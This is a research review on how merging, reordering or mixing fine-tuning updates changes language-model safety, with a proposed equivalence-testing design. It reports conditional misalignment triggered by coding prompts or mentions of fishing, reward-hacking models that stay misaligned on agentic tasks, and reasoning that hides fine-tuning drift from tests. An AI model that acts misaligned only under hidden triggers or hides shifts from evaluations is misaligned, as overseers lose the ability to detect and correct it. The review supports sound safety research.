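Safety can decline slowly at first during fine-tuning and then collapse, so a laboratory may misjudge the versions it skipped if it estimates them by drawing a straight line between the ones it has. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. They tracked how far the weights moved in a "danger direction", which they had found by training a copy of the model on harmful data. Early in training, the weights moved quickly in this direction while the safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. Later the weights moved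 more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.0.

Wang and colleagues compare this to leaving a basin, a region of the weights in which the model stays safe. *AsFT* describes a narrow safety basin where the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Changes along the line between an unaligned model and its aligned version preserve safety, while changes at right angles to it quickly reduce safety. Near the edge of such a basin, a small error in matching the amount of training could greatly change the model's behavior.

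Large steps can also hide that a model learned most of a task before becoming misaligned. Suppose a laboratory merges every ten steps of the DeepSeek-V3.1 runs in the table into one. Even if the condensed run follows the original path exactly, it produces versions only at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40, all after the last safe step. The laboratory would miss the version from step 8, which had learned at least 93% of the task without detectable misalignment. It might conclude that the model cannot learn the task without becoming misaligned.

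Schreiber and Goldstein split the fine-tuning data for GPT-4o into parts and trained on one after another to get intermediate versions of the model. They did not find a part size that worked, because small parts produced no measurable change and large parts skipped the transition.

Skipping the onset of misalignment matters even more in a live stream of updates, because the developer may react to the onset. If a test detects the first signs of misalignment in a five-hour cycle, the developer can hold back that version or change the reward, which changes the later updates. A condensed run with weekly versions could pass the point where the developer would have intervened before anyone tests the model.

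A merged step can also cause a transition that the small steps would have avoided. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and its loss has a curvature of 1 and is lowest when the weight is 1. Suppose also that the model misbehaves whenever the weight is above 1.5. Ten steps at η = 0.18 bring the weight to 0.86, and further small steps never take it past 1. One merged step at η = 1.8 takes it to 1.8. Later steps can bring it back if the data is fixed, but in a live stream, users would already be reacting to the misbehaving version.

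Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, credit Turner and colleagues with showing in 2025 that training can include abrupt transitions. To find these more systematically, Arnold and Lörch, in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, combine a statistical measure of how much a model's outputs change with another model's scores for particular traits described in plain English. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, alignment made up only about 3% of the total change that Arnold and Lörch measured, and it declined after style and persona had changed. An overall measure such as KL divergence could therefore miss the onset of misalignment.

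The point at which misalignment seems to begin also depends on the test. The LessWrong forum post *emergent misalignment evident in activations* describes models trained on data with different shares of bad medical advice. Their internal activations showed signs of misalignment when only 5% of the data was bad, but the best behavioral tests detected it only at 50% or more.

Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar gap when they gave their early-stopped models hostile instructions, such as to be evil. The early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B, which had passed the ordinary test, gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time under these instructions, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained version and 21 to 27% for the control. Most of the change had therefore happened before the ordinary test could detect it. When told to be evil, the early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed much closer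 to its control, at 45% against 36%, while the fully trained version reached 74%.

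## How mixing and ordering data affect safety and values

Rearranging the training data can also hide misalignment from an ordinary test, even if the model still trains on every example. Merging or reordering updates rearranges the data, so a condensed run can change a model's values even with the right step size and amount of training.

### Mixing bad data with good

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code from the original research on emergent misalignment with ordinary chat, for which GPT-4.1 wrote helpful and harmless replies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for one pass on mixtures with different shares of insecure code, using at least three random seeds for each. They asked every model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each, both on their own and with an instruction to write the answer as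 a Python string. The instruction resembles the training data but contains no harmful request. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

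These models looked almost harmless on the plain questions. With the coding prompt, they gave the usual broad range of harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. This is *conditional misalignment*, misaligned behavior that appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training data. Some of it remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

For comparison, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt evoked coding. Mixing in a small share of ordinary chat therefore removed nearly all of the misalignment that a standard test would find, but much less of the misalignment that appeared under coding prompts. The exact proportions mattered little for GPT-4o. Its misalignment rate under the coding prompt rose by less than 3 percentage points as the share of insecure code increased from 20% to 90%. On individual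 questions, models trained on more insecure code sometimes gave fewer misaligned answers, and extra runs with new seeds ruled out chance as the cause.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its loss on insecure code by becoming misaligned either in general or only in contexts that look like coding. Chat examples in the same run probably discourage general misalignment, because a generally misaligned model would give bad chat replies, but they do little to prevent the narrower kind.

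The trigger can be something a user would mention innocently. In another experiment, models were trained on recipes in which only the fish recipes contained poison. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored "on a fishing trip". GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers even to plain questions with only 10% poisoned recipes. DeepSeek-V3.1 also became conditionally misaligned, both from insecure code and from bad security advice. With the bad advice, the trigger was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

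Merging updates could create this kind of misalignment. In the reference run, a week of bad feedback on coding tasks may make the model openly misaligned until training in later weeks corrects it. A condensed run that pools that week's data with a month of ordinary chat may instead produce a model whose misalignment stays hidden until a coding task triggers it.

### Bad data first, good data afterward

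Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code first and then, in a separate fine-tuning run, on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of good chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 0.41% of its answers with the coding prompt were misaligned, ten times the rate on the plain questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. However, 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three seeds). The pattern is more convincing than this one number because it also appeared in GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and models repaired with chat from a different source.

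The sequence seems to leave far less hidden misalignment than the mixture. The insecure-code collection has 6,000 examples, so about 38% of the longest sequence was insecure code. Mixtures with similar proportions of insecure code produced misaligned answers under the coding prompt more than 50 times as often as that sequence did. This fits the earlier results on forgetting, because the good data came last in the sequence.

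But the amounts of data don't match closely enough to isolate the effect of order. The sequential models trained on all the insecure code and then on varying amounts of chat, while the mixtures varied the share of insecure code. The sequence also used two fine-tuning runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule. A clean test would use one schedule and train on the same 16,000 examples in three orders: mixed together, bad examples first, and bad examples last. The closest match to the third order is ordinary emergent misalignment, in which the insecure code comes after the developer's safety training.

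Good data may repair a model's behavior only in the situations they cover. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model learned to cheat to earn rewards during reinforcement learning and then received safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on *agentic* tasks, in which the model acts through tools. The experiment used a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline, so it is closer to a live stream than fine-tuning on fixed examples is.

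The prompts in the training data also matter. Developers sometimes use *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction that makes bad behavior in the training data look acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to behave badly in general. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers with an instruction to give obviously wrong ones. When they repeated that instruction later, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. Self-written answers also lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. Training a model on another version's logged answers in a condensed run could therefore give it a stronger trigger than the deployed model has, and dropping the original instructions could give it a different one.

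### Three harmless tasks in six orders

The order of training data affects safety even when none of the data is harmful. Ung and colleagues found in 2024 that safety suffered more when training on a task came after safety training than when it came before, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) report in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*.

In October 2026, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extended this to three tasks in all six possible orders. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, both already trained as assistants, to complete computer code, summarize German news and answer science questions. The models trained on one task after another using LoRA adapters, with 5,000 examples per task. The researchers then sent each model 240 harmful requests, and a classifier judged whether it had complied. They repeated all six sequences with *replay*, which mixed the same 500 safety examples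 into each task's data. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each final model complied with.

| Order of tasks | Mistral | Mistral with replay | Llama | Llama with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | – | 5.8 | – |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2 | 6.2 | 43.3 | 0.8 |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6 | 6.7 | 52.1 | 1.2 |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8 | 6.2 | 33.8 | 0.8 |
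| Science, code, summaries | 62.5 | 8.8 | 27.9 | 0.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1 | 8.3 | 24.6 | 0.8 |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 2.1 |

Without replay, every order made both models less safe, but by very different amounts. The least safe Llama model fulfilled more than two and a half times as many harmful requests as the safest one. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because the standard deviation across three seeds of the first order was only 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama, compared with 7.4 and 12.2 across the six orders.

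The last task had a large influence. Llama fulfilled 48% of harmful requests on average when science questions came last and 22% when code did. The order of the earlier tasks also mattered. When summaries came last, Mistral fulfilled 73.8% or 62.5% of harmful requests, depending on which of the other two tasks came first. A laboratory cannot predict the result by testing each task on its own. Of the three tasks, science questions did the least damage when Llama learned them first, raising its compliance only from 5.8% to 10.4%.

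Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, offer a possible reason why science questions can be so harmful. Like Guan and colleagues, they found that harmless examples with unusually large gradients damage safety the most. These examples often require a very short answer where the model would normally write a long one. This could explain why science questions did harm at the end of a sequence, but not why they did so little harm to Llama at the start.

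Their results also matter for a condensed run that uses only some of the updates. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B in three separate runs, each on 3,000 of the 15,000 harmless examples in Dolly. Before fine-tuning, the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests was 2.1%. It rose to 5.8% after training on examples with medium-sized gradients, 12.7% with random examples and 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients. All three runs used the same settings and amount of data, so which updates a laboratory leaves out may matter as much as how many.

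### Replaying safety examples

Replay shrank the gap between the safest and least safe orders from 18 points to under 3 for Mistral, and from 33 to little more than 1 for Llama. Much of this is because compliance with replay was already so low. Llama's highest and lowest results with replay were five and two harmful answers out of 240. Without replay, Mistral's highest result was about 1.3 times its lowest, and with replay it was about 1.4 times, so order mattered no less in relative terms.

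The replay in the first table combined two methods, whose effects Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated in further runs. The training loss was

task loss + β × loss on the supplied replies + α × difference from the starting model's scores

With α = 0 and β = 1, the model learns from supplied refusals to harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. With α = 1 and β = 0, it learns to match the starting model's scores for each possible next token on those examples, a form of *distillation*. The next table gives averages over three of the six orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

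| Training | Mistral, harmful requests fulfilled (%) | Mistral, over-refusal (%) | Llama, harmful requests fulfilled (%) | Llama, over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supplied replies | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Distillation on Mistral gives the best evidence that replay can weaken the order effect. The standard deviation of compliance across the three orders was 3.8 points, compared with 10.1 without replay, even though compliance stayed near its starting level, far from zero. This makes sense because distillation pulls the model back toward the same starting point during every task. However, the comparison covers only three orders with one seed.

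Replay did not make over-refusal more consistent across orders. On Mistral, the standard deviation across all six orders was 4.5 points with both kinds of replay and 1.6 without any. Random seeds alone produced a spread of 3.8 points in the replay runs, so the 4.5 points may not come from order at all. Still, the results give no evidence that replay makes every aspect of a model's values independent of order. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between methods, so they would not have revealed the change in refusals.

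The behavior that distillation preserves depends on the model that supplies the scores. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods from research on forgetting, including penalties on weight changes and model merging. Distillation on stored safety examples gave the best balance of safety and task performance, even when the new data contained some harmful examples. The stored scores came from a model that had just finished safety training. Before Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral, it complied with about half of the harmful requests, and distillation largely preserved that compliance.

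A laboratory shouldn't add replay to a condensed run just to make it less sensitive to order. In the six-order experiment, the Mistral model trained with replay fulfilled about 7% of harmful requests, while the one trained without it fulfilled 69%, so the first would have been a poor substitute for the second. If the deployed system used replay, the condensed run needs the same mix of safety examples, spread through its batches in the same proportion, because saving them all for the end would turn replay into a final round of safety training.

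### Safe, unsafe and safe again

A model can return to its old behavior and still respond differently to further training. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on safe replies to harmful requests, then on unsafe replies, and then on safe ones again. They started from models that had only been pretrained and briefly taught to follow instructions, so that earlier safety training would not affect the results.

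In the second stage, safety quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. This *rebound* also happened in the other direction. Models trained on bad advice became misaligned, but a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misalignment.

To test whether the first stage still affected the model, Huang and colleagues began the third stage from second-stage versions whose safety matched the starting model's. They checked safety every 128 steps to find roughly where it crossed the starting level, then tested every step in that range. The chosen versions were within half a percentage point of the starting safety rate. For misalignment, they allowed a difference of 3 points because that test had only 44 prompts. The longer a model had trained in the first stage, the faster it relearned the same behavior, an effect they call *rehearsal priming*.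 Models that had been misaligned and then repaired also became misaligned again faster.

Their explanation starts from S, the probability that the model gives a safe reply. In the simplest version, each reply is a single token and training on one token does not carry over to others. A small training step then changes S by approximately

ηS(1−S) × [D − S × N_safe + (1−S) × N_unsafe]

D, the *driving force*, measures how much more the training data resemble the model's safe replies than its unsafe ones. The other two terms, N_safe and N_unsafe, make up the *rebound force*. N_safe measures how narrow the safe replies are. It is 1 if the model always uses the same refusal and 0.1 if it is equally likely to use any of ten. N_unsafe measures the same thing for unsafe replies.

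If S is 0.9 and N_unsafe is 0.1, the rebound force pushing safety down is −0.89 with a single fixed refusal, but only −0.08 with ten equally likely refusals. Huang and colleagues tested this prediction with four sets of safe replies, ranging from one fixed sentence to rewrites in ten different styles. Starting from the same level of safety, models trained on the narrower sets lost it faster, even when the second stage contained only everyday instructions.

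The formula also implies that the two forces cancel if the training data are a fair sample of the model's own replies, because the average gradient is then zero. This fits the earlier finding that training on a model's own replies reduces safety much less than training on human-written ones.

Rehearsal priming comes from the driving force. Suppose two models both give safe replies 30% of the time and choose among ten possible refusals. One uses all ten equally often, while the other still uses the refusal from its earlier training half the time. If both now train on that refusal, and N_unsafe is again 0.1, the formula predicts that the second model's safety will rise about three and a half times as fast. A test that only counts safe replies would show no difference between the models before this training.

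The measured probabilities support this account. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, versions matched on safety still gave the first stage's safe replies a higher probability if that stage had been longer. Each token in those replies was on average about 12% more likely after a first stage of 1,024 steps than after one of 128. But Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces directly, which is impractical in a large model. The third stage also used the same kind of data as the first, so some of the faster learning may reflect memory of particular replies rather than safety in general.

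This matters if a laboratory shortens a stream of updates by removing those that seem to cancel out, such as a week of bad feedback and the week that corrected it. The condensed model might pass the same tests as the reference model, but the reference model would relearn the bad behavior faster if similar feedback returned.

### Early and late alignment data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied timing on a much larger scale in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in various scenarios. A pretrained model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the added documents, and 9% of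 the time when documents about AI systems behaving well were included throughout training.

They also tried adding the documents only during roughly the last tenth of this training, or only in a short stage at the end. Adding them later had the largest effect before *post-training*, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, for both good and bad documents. This advantage disappeared after identical post-training. Models that saw good documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for those that saw them only at the end.

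The first group was trained on about ten times as many synthetic documents, so this comparison doesn't isolate timing either. The late documents achieved nearly the same result with a tenth of the data, which suggests that they were more effective per document. But the extra early documents may have added little, and Tice and colleagues were able to do only one training run per condition.

The effects of bad documents were less predictable. When Tice and colleagues added them throughout training, the pretrained model chose the misaligned action more often, 51% of the time. After post-training, it did so less often than a model that had never seen the extra documents. Some later insertions, however, left models more misaligned after post-training. Testing a model immediately after training it on reordered data can therefore be misleading about which effects will last.

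### Which updates are safest to move

Moving ordinary task data after safety training, or after the correction of a bad reward, is probably the riskiest reordering. Ung and colleagues' result directly supports this, and the six-order experiment shows that even harmless tasks can do damage. If Cursor corrects a reward in week 20 of a stream, a condensed run that sorts updates by subject could apply part of that correction before the older feedback it was meant to correct.

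Mixing bad data with good can make the condensed model look safer than the deployed one while giving it a hidden trigger. Merging updates within a period of similar feedback should be safer than merging them across a change in the reward or the users. Even early updates aren't always safe to swap, because rehearsal priming shows that some effects of past training can outlast a return to normal behavior.

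If the deployed system already replays safety examples, a laboratory can probably reorder the other updates more freely, at least with regard to compliance with harmful requests. The evidence comes from sequences of only three tasks on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, whereas a live stream has hundreds of updates.

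## Testing whether a condensed run reaches the same values

Nobody appears to have trained one model on a long update stream and another on a condensed version of it, then compared their values. The experiments on step size, order and stale data each cover only part of that comparison. A laboratory could combine them in one experiment, using a model small enough to train many times. The design proposed below builds on those results but is untested as a whole.

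### Five ways to train on one stream

One live run stands in for the deployed model. In each of 64 update cycles, simulated users react to the current version, and the program trains it on their feedback in 16 AdamW steps and logs all the data. The laboratory then trains five groups of models, or *arms*, from the same starting weights and optimizer state.

| Arm | Feedback | Steps | Cumulative learning rate |
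|---|---|---|---|
| Full stream (reference runs) | The log, in its original order | 1,024 at η | 1,024η |
| Merged steps | The log, in its original order | 256 at 2η, with batches four times as large | 512η |
| Merged rounds | New feedback, collected once every four cycles | 1,024 at η | 1,024η |
| Shuffled | The log, in random order | 1,024 at η | 1,024η |
| Grouped | The log, sorted by subject | 1,024 at η | 1,024η |

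The merged-rounds arm needs its own feedback because its users see only every fourth version of the model. It collects four cycles' worth at a time, so the data can be up to 63 steps old instead of 15. To avoid the collapses that Song and colleagues saw, η must be low enough for training to stay stable with a 64-step interval.

The live run is also a check on the reference runs. If the live run's values fall well outside their range, the replay is missing something, such as an unlogged optimizer reset. A single log may also contain a rare event that affects every run trained on it, so the laboratory should repeat the experiment with at least one more live run.

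### What to hold equal

Ideally, the arms would match in data, cumulative learning rate, training loss and KL divergence from the starting model, but no design can match all four. With the square-root rule for Adam, the merged-steps arm has half the cumulative learning rate on the same data. Stopping each arm at the same training loss would leave some with unused data and require a second pass for others. Arms with equal KL divergence can still have different losses. The merged-rounds arm can't have the same data as the other arms.

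It makes sense to fix the amount of data and the scaling rule in the main comparison, as a laboratory condensing a real stream would, and to record the other quantities. A second comparison can use saved versions from each arm that have the same loss on a fixed sample of the log, much as Zhang and colleagues did with learning-rate schedules. If two arms differ in the first comparison but agree in the second, the condensed run probably trained too much or too little, and a different learning rate may fix it. If they still differ at equal loss, path dependence is the more likely cause, and no learning rate will remove it.

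For reinforcement learning, average reward on a fixed set of tasks could take the place of the loss.

### How much shuffling alone changes

Two reference runs can differ simply because the program shuffled the data differently, especially with AdamW, whose running averages of past gradients give batches unequal weight. To measure how easily this order noise can mislead, Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30. He trained 25 models on each mixture for 512 steps, each with its own shuffle, and measured their loss on the same held-out text. He then paired every model from one mixture with every model from the other, 625 pairs in all, and counted how often a pair's losses ranked the mixtures differently from the average losses.

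| Learning rate | Average gap in loss | Standard deviation across shuffles | Pairs with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.0016 | 0.0011 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.0013 | 0.0042 | 43.7% |

At the highest learning rate, comparing a single run per side is little better than guessing, which would give the wrong sign half the time. Even the average gap there, −0.0013, is only about one standard error from zero, so "wrong" in the last row means only that the sign differs from that of the average of 25.

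Sweeney also gives a formula for the number of shuffles per side that a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, at the usual 5% significance level:

runs per side ≈ 15.7 × (order noise / gap)²

If the measured gaps were the true gaps, the comparisons in the three rows would need about 8, 65 and 174 runs per side. The noise also grew with the learning rate. The merged-steps arm has a higher learning rate and larger batches than the reference runs, so its noise may differ from theirs, and the laboratory has to measure the noise in both.

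A laboratory can estimate the noise of a reference run by shuffling the examples within each cycle and keeping the cycles in sequence. Shuffling the whole stream would turn the reference run into the shuffled arm. Sweeney measured loss, but values also vary between runs, as they did across Schreiber and Goldstein's random seeds.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

With three runs per arm, most comparisons would probably find no significant difference whether or not condensing works. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. A nonsignificant result may mean that there is no difference, or that the study was too small to find one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, reports that 108 articles in one psychology journal had used the words "no effect" by August 2016, and that almost all relied on a nonsignificant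 result.

No amount of data can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a study can show that it is smaller than some tolerance. The standard method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure. The researcher first chooses a tolerance, Δ. One test then tries to reject the possibility that the true difference is −Δ or lower, and the other that it is Δ or higher. If d is the measured difference and SE its standard error, the arms count as equivalent when

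(d + Δ)/SE > t and (d − Δ)/SE < −t

where t is the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level, about 1.65 in large samples. This is the same as asking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. It is a 90% interval because each side has its own 5% test.

Lakens points out that combining this procedure with an ordinary test gives four possible results. The examples below use a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points on a measure of values, such as the share of dishonest answers.

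| Measured difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.18 to 0.38 | −0.23 to 0.43 | Equivalent |
| 0.7 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0.37 to 1.03 | Different |
| 0.2 | 0.07 to 0.33 | 0.04 to 0.36 | Different, but by less than the tolerance |
| 0.2 | −0.46 to 0.86 | −0.58 to 0.98 | Undecided |

Small studies usually produce the result in the last row, which is also the one people are most likely to misreport as agreement. The third row shows the opposite mistake. A very large study may find a significant difference that is too small to matter, and a laboratory that relied on the ordinary test would reject a good condensing method.

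The laboratory has to choose the tolerance before it sees the results, because the choice can change the verdict. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) applied the procedure to ten pairs of language models with different internal routing. Five pairs were equivalent at a tolerance of 0.02 in loss, and all ten at 0.03. In the same study, two runs of one configuration with different seeds differed significantly, by 0.013. So a significance test on two individual models can't show whether a difference comes from the training method or from the seed.

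Researchers rarely commit to a tolerance. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one stored with less precise weights, performs as well as the original, and found that researchers had not declared a numerical tolerance in advance for any of them.

A good starting point for the tolerance is the smallest change that would make a developer act. If a one-point rise in dishonest answers would lead Cursor to hold back a release, half a point is a reasonable tolerance. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect, but that rule works poorly here because a laboratory with a small budget would get a loose standard and pass more easily.

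### Forty-four runs per arm

Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points in both arms, and the tolerance is 0.5. Lakens's approximation for the number of runs is

runs per arm = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.8/0.5)² ≈ 44

The first number in the brackets sets the 5% error rate of each test. The second gives an 80% chance that both tests succeed if the true difference is zero. With 44 runs per arm, the standard error is 0.17 points, so the measured difference must be within about 0.22 points of zero for the interval to fit inside the tolerance.

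Assuming zero difference favors the condensed run. If its true difference is 0.2 points, well within the tolerance, the chance of passing falls to about 54%. Doubling the tolerance to one point cuts the number of runs needed to about 11 per arm, and halving it to 0.25 points raises the number to 176. The approximation is slightly too low for small numbers of runs, and *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* gives the exact method.

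Those numbers are for a single measure. If the laboratory wants the arms to agree on three independent measures, such as refusals, honesty and acceptance of oversight, an 80% chance of passing each one gives a 51% chance of passing all three. Raising the overall chance to 80% takes about 61 runs per arm.

Nobody will train a model the size of Composer 2 that many times. But all four condensed arms can share the same reference runs, and a laboratory can replace some of the slow reference runs with a larger number of quick condensed ones. Thirty reference runs and 83 merged ones give the same precision as 44 of each. With fewer than 22 reference runs, no number of condensed runs can reach that precision. For a very large model, the realistic options are to accept a tolerance of several points or to validate the method on smaller models and hope that it carries over. The second option is risky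 because susceptibility to misalignment depended on model size in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments.

Passing the test means that the two methods agree on average, not that any one condensed run will match any one reference run. With noise of 0.8 points in each, two runs would be within half a point of each other only about a third of the time, even if the averages were identical. The same is true of two reference runs, so a condensing method could do better only by reproducing the noise itself.

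The laboratory should compare the spread of the results as well as their averages. If 2 of 44 reference runs become openly misaligned and none of the merged runs do, the averages may still agree even though the merged runs did not reproduce what may be the most important outcome. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, so the laboratory should do more runs before drawing a conclusion.

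### Measuring values with known precision

So far the 0.8 points have been an assumption. The best available guide to the real figure is from October 2026, when Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured the precision of a test of values before using it. The test has three parts:

- **Self-interest:** whether the model declines options that would give it more resources, access or influence than its task needs.
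- **Oversight:** whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
- **Harmful requests:** whether it refuses 35 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

Each of the first two parts has 30 questions in six wordings, for a total of 180 prompts. Another language model classifies the answers. Answers to different wordings of a question tend to agree, so Kaplan treats the 30 questions as the independent units when calculating confidence intervals.

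Every model answered every prompt twice, and the differences between the two sets of answers, which are due to chance, gave the noise floor. Across 40 models and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points in either direction. The signed differences averaged 0.6 points because positive and negative ones partly canceled. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected from chance alone. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and only 2 to 16% from the classifier, so adding questions would reduce the noise much more than improving the classifier.

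Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical answers, a known share of which were subtly harmful. The smallest change in self-interest that the test could detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. For harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

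For Qwen with reasoning, a detectable change of 3.2 points corresponds to noise of about 0.8 points in each model's score. The example above therefore has a realistic amount of noise, but all of it would come from measurement. If shuffling the data added another 0.8 points of noise, each arm would need nearly 90 runs instead of 44. Sampling more answers from each model reduces measurement noise with much less compute than training more models, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Kaplan trained only three of the fine-tuned versions twice, so his results don't give a good estimate of that variation.

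The most surprising result was that reasoning hid most of the change caused by harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on data that was 75% harmful, Qwen's self-interest score with reasoning was only 1.2 points lower than after fine-tuning on correct advice. The 90% interval was within 3 points of zero, so the two versions would have passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of 3 points. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. Kaplan found no sign that the model reached harmful conclusions in its reasoning and then covered them up, since its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers.

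A comparison of condensed and reference runs should test every model with reasoning on and off. It should also include prompts that resemble the training data, since a model may be misaligned only in that context. It should report each measure separately. In Kaplan's preliminary run, a fully harmful fine-tune lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points, but the average over seven dimensions moved by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

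Readings of the unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between rented servers, far more than a tolerance of 0.5. The laboratory should therefore run all the arms on the same server or spread each arm evenly over several.

Equal scores can also hide opposite changes on individual questions. In 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found that the share of questions that only one of the two models got right was typically about five times the difference in their scores. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Two models could likewise each refuse 90% of harmful requests but comply with different ones. Reference runs also disagree with each other on some questions, so the useful test is whether a condensed run disagrees with a reference run on more questions than two reference runs disagree on.

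The number of questions a test needs depends on how often the two models differ. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, compressed models typically differed from the original on 14% of questions. Singh calculates that 2,164 questions are needed to show that two such models are within 2 points of each other, if both answer the same questions. Lakens's formula, which accounts for both one-sided tests having to succeed, gives about 3,000.

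### Matched models that later diverge

None of these tests covers the strictest meaning of "the same values", which is that both models respond alike to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, July 2026) showed how far two apparently matched models can diverge after the same further training. The team continued pretraining OLMo-2-1B, a partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights, on 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or text about safety, which included harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe replies. Both versions then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

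At that point the web version refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety version 88.2%. Their scores on general ability and following instructions were also within about a point of each other. Lu and colleagues then gave both the same DPO training on 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for general helpfulness. The web version's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety version's by 24.0, which left the safety version about 7 points higher.

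The same thing happened with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 in the safety version. In a check on one seed, DPO had moved the weights of both versions by almost exactly the same distance, so neither had simply changed less than the other.

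Order also had a large effect here. Two further versions trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. DPO then lowered average refusal across three sets of harmful requests by about 21 points in the version that trained on the safety text last, and by about 36 points in the version that trained on it first. A shuffled or grouped run could plausibly introduce a similar difference that doesn't show until the next update.

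The evidence that the versions matched beforehand is weaker than it looks, because Lu and colleagues relied partly on nonsignificant differences across three seeds. The p-value for the web and safety versions was 0.069. But the web version initially refused slightly more often, so a higher starting refusal rate can't explain why the safety version kept more of its refusals.

It is uncertain how much this matters for a deployed model. The benefit of the safety text shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when Lu and colleagues added it to a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The effect was also limited to refusals, including refusals of harmless requests, and tests of flattery and other values showed no consistent difference. A series of fine-tuning updates differs from extra pretraining, so neither the large effect nor the small one carries over directly.

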